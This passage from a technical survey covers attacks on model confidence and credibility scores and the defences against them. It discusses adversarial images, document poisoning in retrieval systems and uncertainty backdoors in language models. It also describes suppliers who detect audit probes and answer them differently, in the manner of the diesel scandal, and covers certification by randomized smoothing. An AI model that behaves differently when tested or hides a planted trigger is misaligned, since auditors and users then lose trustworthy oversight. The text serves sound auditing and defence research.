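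Training the probes on attacked images did not solve the problem. For Gemma on POPE, the probe with the least robustness training had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. More robustness training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it on clean images to 0.629. The highest AUROC under attack for any model was 0.536. Training did not change the hidden states that the probes used as input, so a probe could become more robust only by ignoring the directions the attack used. Retraining the vision-language model itself might work better, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not try it.

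### A separate model as verifier

A natural remedy is to have a second, independently trained model, the verifier, judge the answer using the image and the question. The table gives the verifier's AUROC, averaged over twelve pairs of answering model and verifier. The answering model's response stayed the same in every case.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
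| None: images made to attack the answering model | 0.571 |
| Sees only whether the verifier approves | 0.601 |
| Sees the verifier's score | 0.480 |
| Has the verifier's gradients | 0.287 |

The attacker did limited damage without access to the verifier, whereas the answering model's own score had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same images. The results for no access and approval-only access are too close to rank. Once the attacker could see the score, the verifier did worse than chance. White-box access reduced the AUROC to 0.223 for the nine pairs in which the attack could compute exact gradients.

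Some items survived the query attacks because the verifier's original scores for them had high confidence. For the strongest pair, scores that the attack failed to push across the decision threshold started an average of 0.335 away from it, compared with 0.047 for those that crossed. A better verifier should therefore be harder to attack by query. The verifiers tested here were weak even on clean images, where they achieved 0.655, while the answering models' own scores typically achieved 0.72 to 0.83. A hospital that switched to such a verifier would lose some accuracy on clean images in exchange for protection that lasts only while the verifier's scores and parameters stay secret.

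Secrecy does not help if the attacker controls evidence that the verifier relies on. Many language systems retrieve documents before they answer, and a verifier can then check whether the documents support the answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested such a check after planting false passages in a collection of building regulations. With no defence at the retrieval stage, the verifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.21. It approved 115 wrong answers, 110 of which cited a planted passage that supported them. Among approved answers that cited no planted passage, the AUROC was 0.81. The check worked as designed, but it tested whether answers agreed with the documents, some of which were false.

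### Confidence that the model states in words

Users can also ask a language model to rate its own confidence. This works with any commercial model, but the ratings may carry little information even without an attacker. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an on-device model's stated confidence averaged about 99%. Agreement among five sampled answers still separated right answers from wrong ones.

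Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that models state. Their attacker sees only the model's written output and can alter the question, the system prompt or the worked example that shows the model how to respond. Some attacks make small changes that preserve the meaning. Another finds a string of words that lowers confidence on many questions, so inserting it once into a system prompt would affect every later user.

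The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse. The attacks also changed many answers, including all the previously correct ones in some settings. Unlike the image attack, they therefore do not isolate the effect on confidence from the effect on the answer. They are mainly relevant to the threat of flooding reviewers, because they aimed only to lower confidence, not to raise it in wrong answers. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with further checks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

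### How well paraphrase-based scores hold up

Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack scores that compare several answers, so their results provide little direct evidence about SPUQ or about scores that alter the image. Of the seven methods they studied, only CCPS is perturbation-based, and it perturbs the model's internal states.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, came closer to a direct test. They compared 19 scores on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using trivia questions and mathematical word problems. To compute one of the scores, Self-Detection, they asked the model five paraphrases of a question, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy over the groups. Typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on how well most of the scores ranked answers. Adding an instruction to answer with complete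 confidence worsened the rankings more, particularly for scores based on token probabilities in GPT-4o-mini. Scores based on agreement between answers, a group that includes Self-Detection, were less affected.

For GPT-4o-mini, an automated search tuned the instruction against three scores, two of which measure agreement between answers. The greater resilience of agreement-based scores therefore isn't only due to the attacker ignoring them. But none of the three uses paraphrases, so the attack on Self-Detection was transferred from other scores. The attack also used the same instruction for every question, which makes it much weaker than one fitted to each input.

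When a gate used Self-Detection, its threshold was also less accurate than with most other scores. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share caught on new questions was from that target. With Llama-3-8B and thresholds set on the same kind of trivia questions as the test, Self-Detection missed the target by an average of 8.2 percentage points, while most other scores missed by less than 5. One likely reason is that Self-Detection has only seven possible values, one for each way five answers can be grouped (five alike, four and one, and so on), which leaves few usable thresholds.

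A paraphrase-based score might catch attacks that reword the question. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to find paraphrases that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the error depends on that particular wording, further paraphrases should often bring back the correct answer and lower the score. But as with noise checks on images, an attacker who knows about the score would look for a wording that still produces the error after paraphrasing.

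Planted text may make this easier, because the same false passage can accompany every paraphrase. In an example from *LODESTAR* (2026), a system answered from each of ten passages separately, and its least uncertain answer was a wrong one based on the misleading passage. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) also found that misleading context can produce wrong answers with high certainty. But in *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), one way of manipulating prompts consistently raised the models' uncertainty, which could have warned a user.

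With a vision-language model, all the paraphrases share the same image. An attacker with white-box access could therefore try to find one image that produces the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, or one that preserves the correct answer to the original question while changing the answers to its paraphrases. None of these studies tested either attack. An evaluation should use paraphrases that the attacker did not use to find the image, since a real system would generate new ones for each question.

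## When the supplier of the model manipulates the score

An attacker who alters inputs can't change the model, but the company that trains or hosts it can change how it answers, and may have a reason to. A vendor seeking approval for a diagnostic product would like its errors to look as stable as its correct answers. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants might like some correct predictions to look doubtful, which would give it grounds to send those applicants to a slow manual review without refusing them.

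The party at risk here is an outside auditor or a buyer. Their perturbation test assumes that the supplier's system treats altered copies of an input the same way it would treat a customer's inputs.

### Probes that a supplier can recognise

The altered copies, or probes, often look unlike real inputs, so a supplier can train a program to recognise them and process them differently. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this to the diesel scandal, in which Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them.

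The standard demonstration concerns LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a single prediction. Both change the input's features, observe the output and fit a simple linear model whose coefficients show how much each feature mattered. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, combined a biased model $f$ with a harmless model $\psi$ and a detector that chooses between them:

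$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector takes } x \text{ for a real input} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model makes biased decisions about real applicants but returns mostly harmless ones to the explanation method. To build the detector that separates real inputs from the method's probes, Slack and colleagues perturbed every example in a dataset and trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to tell the originals from the perturbed copies. The copies are easy to distinguish because perturbing features separately breaks the relations between them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a SHAP probe that pairs a very large house with a very low price.

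Slack and colleagues used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third, while the harmless model used one unrelated feature. The table shows how often the attack displaced race or gender as the most important feature, and how often the combined classifier made the same prediction as the biased model on real cases.

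| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement, LIME version | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The disguise that fooled SHAP also changed a quarter of the classifier's decisions about real communities. The attacker also needs to know roughly how the auditor perturbs inputs. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so auditors can partly protect themselves by keeping their choice of perturbations secret.

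### What carries over to credibility scores

Slack and colleagues studied explanations of predictions on tabular data, not images. They measured which feature an explanation ranked first and did not measure whether the prediction looked stable. A photograph rotated by two degrees may look more natural than a loan application with LIME's noise added, which would make it harder for the detector to recognize.

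However, making every prediction look stable is easier than fooling LIME, because the supplier does not need to detect which images are probes. The supplier can have the model repeat its earlier answer whenever an image closely resembles one it has just received. Kalita and Singh's consistency score would then be exactly 1 for every prediction, right or wrong, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Slack and colleagues did not test this method, but its effect follows from the definition of the score.

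A supplier can also manipulate the reference data and leave the model unchanged. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) describes an attack that biases the sample of background cases that SHAP compares an input with. The attack made a sensitive feature look less important on four datasets, and an auditor with limited access to the data and model would struggle to detect it. Credibility scores that rely on reference data have the same weakness. For example, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise check bases its threshold on the spread of responses to clean images. A supplier who chose unusually unstable clean images would raise the threshold, and the check would miss more tampering.

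### More realistic probes

If probes can be detected because they look artificial, an obvious remedy is to make them look real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the probes in LIME and SHAP with examples from data generators, which learn the distribution of the training data and produce new cases from it. To make the test fair, they gave the attacker the same generators.

The best generator, built from random trees, made LIME considerably harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit and helped SHAP somewhat less, but it did not protect LIME on Communities and Crime. Many of that dataset's features are population shares that must sum to one, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators missed this constraint while the attacker's detector learned it. Another generator, based on a neural network, made LIME easier to fool than before. Because the auditor needs the training data to build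 a generator, the researchers also recommend that the law require suppliers of sensitive models to provide it.

Probes for a credibility score must be realistic, and they must also have the same correct answer as the original. A generated X-ray may look natural yet contain a shadow that the original lacks, in which case the label ought to change. Realistic probes are also still near copies of one image, so a supplier that keeps records could match them even if an auditor spreads them over several days and accounts.

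Another approach is to look for signs of cheating in the answers. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, use only queries and a set of real cases that the auditor has collected. For each answer, they find the nearest real cases and measure the typical distance to those with the same answer, $d_{\text{same}}$, and to those with a different one, $d_{\text{other}}$. The answer's normality is

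$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

A low value means the answer is inconsistent with its neighbours. If low values are much more common for probes than for real inputs, the supplier is probably treating probes differently.

On the same three datasets, the method separated all the dishonest classifiers from the honest ones, but for LIME the margin was tiny. One honest classifier scored 0.11 on the measure of suspicion and two dishonest ones scored 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer knew which classifiers were dishonest, so they could see which thresholds worked, but an auditor has to choose one in advance. The method would probably also miss a supplier who repeats earlier answers, since giving a near copy the same answer as the original looks normal.

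### Doubt built into the model

The next two manipulations happen during training and directly target a model's ordinary confidence. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted one that makes a language model uncertain without changing its chosen answer. They retrained four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions so that a trigger, such as a short phrase or a Shakespearean style, spread the probability more evenly over the options. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so an auditor who did not know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

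The short phrase raised uncertainty on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the fourth. Any increase counted as a success, so these rates do not measure how many answers a gate would have rejected. On biomedical questions, the rate fell to 57.2% for Mistral-7B but stayed high for the other models. The backdoor was hard to remove. The attack still worked every time after Mistral-7B was trained further on 2,000 clean questions, and deleting the smallest 20% of the model's parameters only reduced the success rate to 76.8%.

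Zeng and colleagues did not test scores that compare several answers. If a system draws its answers at random, flatter probabilities would make the answers disagree more often, which would lower the score. With six equally likely options, for example, two draws agree only one time in six. If the system always takes the most probable option, the answers could still agree despite the flatter probabilities, and the score would not fall.

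*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model owner who lowers the model's confidence for a chosen group. Its method, Mirage, retrains the model to give that group class probabilities that are closer to equal, with a small lead for the correct class. In one test, the group was borrowers under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model was still right about 94% of the time for them, but it was trained toward a confidence of 60%. Across five datasets, overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

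Like ACE, Mirage shrinks the logit margin, so it would probably lower label stability too. With two classes, the margin is only 0.41 at 60% confidence, compared with 2.75 at 94%.

### Proving calibration without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A supplier could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular hidden model.

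That is not enough here. Rabanser and colleagues prove that one can add neurons to any feed-forward network that shift its logits in a chosen region of inputs and leave all other outputs unchanged. The doctored network would pass a proof of correct computation, because its low confidence really is its output. A proof that the training was honest would help, but it is feasible only for simple models. They therefore have the supplier prove that the model is calibrated:

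1. The supplier commits to a model, which means that it cannot swap the model later without detection.
2. For every labelled case in a reference set, it proves that the committed model produced the probabilities.
3. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and adds up the confidence and the number of correct answers in each bin, all in encrypted form.
4. It proves that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is within a public tolerance in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

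In the strongest version, the auditor provides the reference set, so the supplier cannot pick easy cases. Letting the supplier use its own hidden data is easier, but the auditor then has to trust that the data are representative.

The table gives the computation required per case on a laptop, with totals calculated for the reference sets that Rabanser and colleagues used. The figures for faces are estimates.

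| Task | Time per case | Data exchanged per case | Cases | Total time | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment, small network | 0.42 s | 2.79 MB | 9,000 | 1 hour | 25 GB |
| Income, small network | 0.73 s | 4.84 MB | 9,769 | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| Age from a face, ResNet-50 | 333 s | 1.27 GB | 4,741 | 18 days | 6 TB |

The check can detect manipulation only in cases that the reference set covers. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed members of the targeted group from the set. Untouched predictions can also mask the manipulation if they fall into the same bin. In the loan test, the targeted group's intended confidence was 34 percentage points below its accuracy, but the gap in the affected bin was only 11 points, presumably for this reason. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group should run the check on that group separately.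 A failed check justifies an investigation but doesn't prove bad intent, since many models are miscalibrated by accident.

The proof is for ordinary confidence. To cover Kalita and Singh's consistency score, the supplier would have to prove seven runs per case instead of one, which would take about four months for the face model on the same laptop. This would rule out repeated answers, because each output would have to follow from its own input and the committed parameters. The supplier could still use Slack and colleagues' trick by building the detector into the committed model.

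### What an auditor can claim

An auditor who can only send queries can report the answers the supplier's service gave to stated inputs on a stated date, and the score those answers produce. If the inputs are labelled, the auditor can also report how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones in the test. To claim that the score works as well for customers, the auditor needs evidence that the supplier did not treat the test queries differently from customers' queries.

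A supplier may need to change very few answers to mislead an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) examines audits that compare how often a model approves two groups. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, a supplier can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. The auditor can include canaries, which are queries whose honest answers it already knows, perhaps because it obtained them through an ordinary customer account. By the paper's formula, if the supplier fails to recognise each canary 80% of the time, five canaries would expose those two changes with a probability of only 2%.

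Their remedy is to make the supplier answer 2,000 queries and then retrieve 400 of the answers with a cryptographic method that conceals which ones. Retrieval takes milliseconds per answer for a set of this size. Changing 220 answers is enough to give a supplier a 95% chance of passing, but it raises the chance of detection to 37%. Fewer changes might also be enough. A supplier who changed ten answers would pass about half the time, with only a 2% chance of detection.

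Even if the auditor conceals its choice of queries, the supplier can still see that many of the queries for a credibility score are near copies of each other. Canaries are more useful. The auditor can submit an altered image alone through a customer account, then submit it again with the original during the audit. If the two answers for the altered image differ, the supplier may be reusing answers it gave to near copies, although a model update or randomness in the output could also explain the difference.

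More queries cannot always make up for missing access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to identify when a supplier answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Given only the predicted label, the detectors had an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries they used. Adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layers raised it by another 0.11. The models were small and their inputs had five features, so the gains may differ in larger systems. The result for labels alone is easier to generalise, because a plausible label does not reveal which input produced it. Explanations do not make up for missing access either. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a supplier can make an unfair model look fair, even when its predictions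 are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

An auditor needs the weights or a proof of computation to claim that one fixed model produced all the answers in an audit. To claim that customers get the same model, the auditor also needs the supplier to prove that this model produced the live answers, or at least a random sample of them. With the weights, the auditor can run the model on its own machines, where the supplier cannot see the queries, and can compute the gradients for an adaptive attack on the score. Even with the weights, the auditor cannot claim that the model has no backdoor just because the tests did not trigger one.

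## Guarantees about how far the score can be moved

When an attack on a score fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate is a proven limit on how far any attack within a stated budget can move the score. Some published guarantees for credibility scores are certificates in this sense. Others concern different properties, such as whether an algorithm has found the solution it was designed to find.

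### What the theorems about the credibility profile cover

Chamon and colleagues require a credibility measure to have theoretical guarantees, and they prove several for the credibility profile. All of them assume that the submitted input $x_0$ is fixed. The main theorem identifies a local optimum of the trade-off between small losses and a small distance from $x_0$, which is global if the losses are convex functions of the input. The Bayesian result is another interpretation of the same optimum.

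A user therefore knows that a converged run of the algorithm has found at least a local solution to the stated problem. Guaranteeing protection against an attacker would require a theorem that compares the profiles of $x_0$ and an altered input $x_0+\delta$, and none of their theorems does this.

For neural networks, the main theorem also assumes something about the shape of each loss near the optimised point $x^\dagger$. Writing $\ell_k(x)$ for the loss at input $x$, one can rearrange the assumption into

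$$\ell_k(x)^2 \ge \ell_k(x^\dagger)^2 + (x-x^\dagger)^\top \nabla\big(\ell_k^2\big)(x^\dagger)$$

so the squared loss has to stay above its tangent plane at $x^\dagger$. This is enough to make $x^\dagger$ a local minimum, but it gives no information about where the minimum goes when $x_0$ changes.

The definition of the profile does imply a crude limit. The optimisation never moves the input further than the reduction in the losses can offset, which was about 1.35 in the earlier ten-class example. Two nearly identical inputs could therefore still have optimised points about 2.7 apart, whereas a useful bound would shrink with the attacker's budget.

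### When the optimised point is stable

The following derivation is made here and does not come from Chamon and colleagues' paper. Let $F(x) = \sum_k \ell_k(x)^2/w_k$ be the fit term of their objective. It is $\rho$-weakly convex if adding $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|x\|^2$ makes it convex, so $\rho$ limits how sharply $F$ can curve downwards. Let $a$ and $b$ be two submitted inputs, and $a^\star$ and $b^\star$ their optimised points. The gradient of the objective is zero at each optimised point, so

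$$\nabla F(a^\star) = 2(a - a^\star), \qquad \nabla F(b^\star) = 2(b - b^\star)$$

Weak convexity limits how much the gradient can fall between the two points:

$$\big(\nabla F(a^\star) - \nabla F(b^\star)\big)^\top (a^\star - b^\star) \ge -\rho\,\|a^\star - b^\star\|^2$$

Substituting the gradients and rearranging gives

$$(2-\rho)\,\|a^\star - b^\star\|^2 \le 2\,(a-b)^\top(a^\star - b^\star) \le 2\,\|a-b\|\,\|a^\star - b^\star\|$$

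If $\rho < 2$, it follows that

$$\|a^\star - b^\star\| \le \frac{2}{2-\rho}\,\|a-b\|$$

With a convex fit term ($\rho = 0$), the optimised point moves no further than the input. With $\rho = 1$ it can move up to twice as far, and with $\rho = 1.8$ up to ten times as far. Bounding the credences also requires a limit on how fast the losses change. If a loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, an attacker with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ can move that class's credence by at most $2G\epsilon/(2-\rho)$.

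Nothing guarantees that $\rho$ is below 2 for a deep network. Many, including the standard ResNet and DenseNet designs, use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and puts creases in the losses. Where a crease forms a ridge, no finite $\rho$ is large enough. For example, if the input is a single number and $F(x) = 2(1-|x|)$ between $-1$ and $1$ and zero elsewhere, there is a ridge at 0. The optimised point is 1 for an input of 0.01 and $-1$ for an input of $-0.01$, so an attacker can move the optimised point by 2 by changing the input by 0.02.

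A network with smooth functions instead of ReLU may have a finite $\rho$, but someone would have to prove a bound on it across the whole region the attacker can reach. Raising the weights $w_k$ lowers $\rho$ (doubling them all halves it), but it also brings the profile closer to the network's ordinary output, which the method was supposed to improve on.

### Averaging the score over noise

Randomised smoothing avoids these difficulties because it needs no assumption about the network. It replaces a score $s$ between 0 and 1 with its average over Gaussian noise:

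$$\bar{s}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[s(x+\eta)], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight bound for votes, where $s$ is 1 if the network picks a given class and 0 otherwise. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to confidence scores. They did so because a vote at 51% confidence counts as much as one at 99%, and in their tests the certified radius had very little correlation with the network's confidence.

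To derive the bound, suppose that the average around $x$ is $p$ and nothing else is known about $s$. An attacker moves the input a distance $r$ to $x'$, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Copies on the far side of $x$ become less likely and copies beyond $x'$ more likely. The average falls furthest if $s$ equals 1 on the copies whose probability shrinks most and 0 on the rest. For Gaussian noise, this depends only on a copy's position along the line from $x$ to $x'$, so the worst possible score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. For the average to be $p$, the boundary has to lie at $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ along that line, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. After the move, the centre is closer to the boundary by $r$. Therefore

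$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; \bar{s}(x') \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the average score is 0.9, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. An L2 change of 0.5 can reduce this by at most 1, and $\Phi(0.28)$ is 0.61, so no attack of that size can push the average below 0.61. If $s$ is the softmax probability of the predicted class, a lower bound above 0.5 also guarantees that the smoothed classifier keeps its label. A smoothed stability score doesn't guarantee this, because it could stay high while the label changes.

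The floor drops quickly for the L-infinity budgets common in attack papers. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of 1.74.

| L-infinity budget | L2 change allowed | Floor for an average score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.01 |

Converting one budget into the other does not loosen the guarantee here. The attacker can change every value by the full amount, and if the worst-case boundary faces that direction, the score falls to 0.01. Guaranteeing a higher minimum score requires more noise or more knowledge about the score.

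The input a gate receives may already have been altered, but the bound also limits how far the original's score can be from the received input's score. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and both $\sigma$ and the attacker's L2 budget are 0.5. If the received image has an average score above 0.967, the original would have passed too. If the score is below 0.437, the original would have failed. Between these values, the bound does not settle whether the original would have passed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) applies a similar threshold test to inputs that combine text and images. It computes the worst score over all texts and images within separate budgets and checks that this score stays on the same side of the threshold.

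A ranking is harder to protect than a single score, because attacks such as ACE push the scores of correct and wrong predictions in opposite directions. A correct prediction is guaranteed to stay ahead of a wrong one only if its value of $\Phi^{-1}(\bar{s})$ is higher by more than $2r/\sigma$. With the same noise and budget, a correct prediction at 0.9 is guaranteed to stay ahead only of wrong predictions below 0.24.

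*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses the same worst case to bound the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if wrong). The bound uses the confidence floor for every correct prediction and the ceiling for every wrong one. A correct prediction with confidence 0.9 then contributes 0.15 instead of 0.01, and a wrong one with confidence 0.6 contributes 0.80 instead of 0.36. The calculation requires labelled images, so it describes a test set and cannot identify wrong predictions once the model is in use.

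### Using the whole distribution of scores

The worst case above assumes that 90% of the noisy copies score 1 and the rest score 0, but the sampled scores usually don't follow this pattern. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network that returns 0.55 on every noisy copy, whose average could not fall.

Their tighter bound treats each score level separately. The average score equals the area under the curve that gives, for each level $t$, the probability that a noisy copy scores at least $t$. Each of these probabilities is an average of zeros and ones, so the earlier bound applies to it, and adding up the results gives

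$$\bar{s}(x') \ge \int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(P[s(x+\eta) \ge t]\big) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) dt$$

In practice, Kumar and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over a finite list of levels.

Suppose half the copies score 0.8 and half score 1, so the average is again 0.9. Because every copy scores at least 0.8, only the area between 0.8 and 1 can shrink. After an L2 change of 0.5, the floor is $0.8 + 0.2\,\Phi(-1) = 0.83$.

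This calculation assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, but a user can only estimate them from samples. Kumar and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. With those settings, they had to subtract about 0.006 from each estimated probability. Even if all 100,000 copies score at least 0.8, a user can only conclude that 99.4% of all possible copies do. The table applies this correction to the example, again with $\sigma = 0.5$.

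| Information used | Floor at L2 0.5 | Floor at L2 1.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Average only, known exactly | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Average only, 100,000 samples | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Whole distribution, known exactly | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Whole distribution, 100,000 samples | 0.78 | 0.13 |

Sampling error hardly matters at the smaller budget, but at the larger one it removes most of the gain, because the attacker could shift the distribution of copies towards the rare ones that the samples missed. Kumar and colleagues used the tighter bound on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and certified significantly more images than with the average alone.

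### What smoothing costs

Sampling error also limits the certified radius, the L2 distance within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps its label. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, one can conclude only that the true share exceeds 99.993% at the usual error level, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8 times $\sigma$, however stable the network is.

Computation is the larger burden. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that certifying one ImageNet image in Cohen and colleagues' original work took about 110 seconds on a single graphics card, which would amount to more than 1,500 hours for 50,000 images. Smoothing a perturbation-based score multiplies the computation. Each sample of Kalita and Singh's consistency score needs seven runs of the network, so 100,000 samples need 700,000 runs. The credibility profile would need a separate optimisation for every sample.

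A user who only wants to know whether a score exceeds a threshold can often stop sampling earlier. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that ten samples may be enough to show that an image cannot be certified, making the other 99,990 unnecessary. To allow early stopping, Voráček uses confidence sequences, which control the chance that any of the successive intervals is wrong. Ordinary confidence intervals checked after every sample don't control this, because each check adds another chance of error.

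Noise also makes the predictions worse. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| L2 radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The last row is roughly an L-infinity budget of 2/255 at this image size, which most attack papers would consider small.

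### Recent results

Work since 2025 has improved the bounds and reduced the computation they require. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a certified radius that also uses a limit on how fast the original network's output can change, which the standard bound ignores.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replaced most of the sampling with ProxC, a check that takes little compute. Their ImageNet comparison includes LipNeXt, a network whose certificate needs no sampling. The smoothed rows use $\sigma = 0.5$.

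| Method | L2 radius | Correct and certified | Runs per image | Guarantee holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 56.1% | 2,000 | Each image |
| ProxC, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 48.5% | 51 | The average over images |
| LipNeXt-2B | 0.14 | 41.2% | 1 | Each image |
| Smoothing, vision transformer | 0.25 | 55.2% | 10,000 | Each image |
| Smoothing, vision transformer | 0.50 | 51.6% | 10,000 | Each image |

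ProxC adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence on that noisy copy exceeds a threshold (the other 50 runs determine the label). To set the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled clean images, then choose a value that few noisy copies of the failing images exceed. This guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of inputs will be approved after an attacker has changed their prediction.

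To make this hold for every attack within the radius, Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate at a stricter level, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - r/\sigma)$. At a radius of 0.14, the level is 2.7%, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. At 0.5, the level is 0.4%, and the share of images that were correct and certified fell to 28%. At 0.75, the level is below 0.1%, which would take about 1,200 calibration images to verify. They used at most 500, and their table has no ProxC entry at that radius.

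RRISE trains a second network to predict the result of smoothing in one run. Park and colleagues use held-out images to set a safety margin, which they subtract from the network's output. The share of images that were both correctly classified and certified stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the share under full sampling, and after about 100,000 queries the method had saved as much computation as training had used. But the safety margin is valid only if the input comes from the same distribution as the held-out images. An attacker could search for an input on which the second network predicts too large a radius. ProxC is safer in this respect, because only the clean image behind an attacked input has to resemble the calibration images.

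### The no-flip certificate

Kalita and Singh offer a guarantee that needs only one run of the network per image and no labels. It concerns their six mild changes and uses the inequality that a label can flip only if the logit margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the displacement of the logits. For each of $n$ calibration images, they apply the changes and record

$$R(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\max_k \|\Delta_k\|_2$$

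where $\Delta_k$ is the displacement that change $k$ causes. They sort these values and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$. With 1,000 images and $\beta = 0.05$, this is the 951st smallest. They certify a new image if its margin exceeds $\hat{q}$.

If a certified image flips, its $R$ must be at least as large as its margin, and therefore larger than $\hat{q}$. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its $R$ is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ values, so this happens with probability at most $\beta$.

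The table gives averages over 84 runs with frozen networks.

| $\beta$ | Images certified | Certified and flipped | Accuracy of certified images | Accuracy of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run exceeded its limit. At the 5% level, the worst run had a flip rate of 0.3%, and the share of images certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs.

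The 5% limit is a percentage of all images, so if 23.2% are certified, the guarantee would permit about a fifth of those to flip, although almost none did. The guarantee also does not cover the high accuracy of certified images. Within a run, the rule accepts every image whose margin exceeds a fixed number, and predictions with large margins are usually right.

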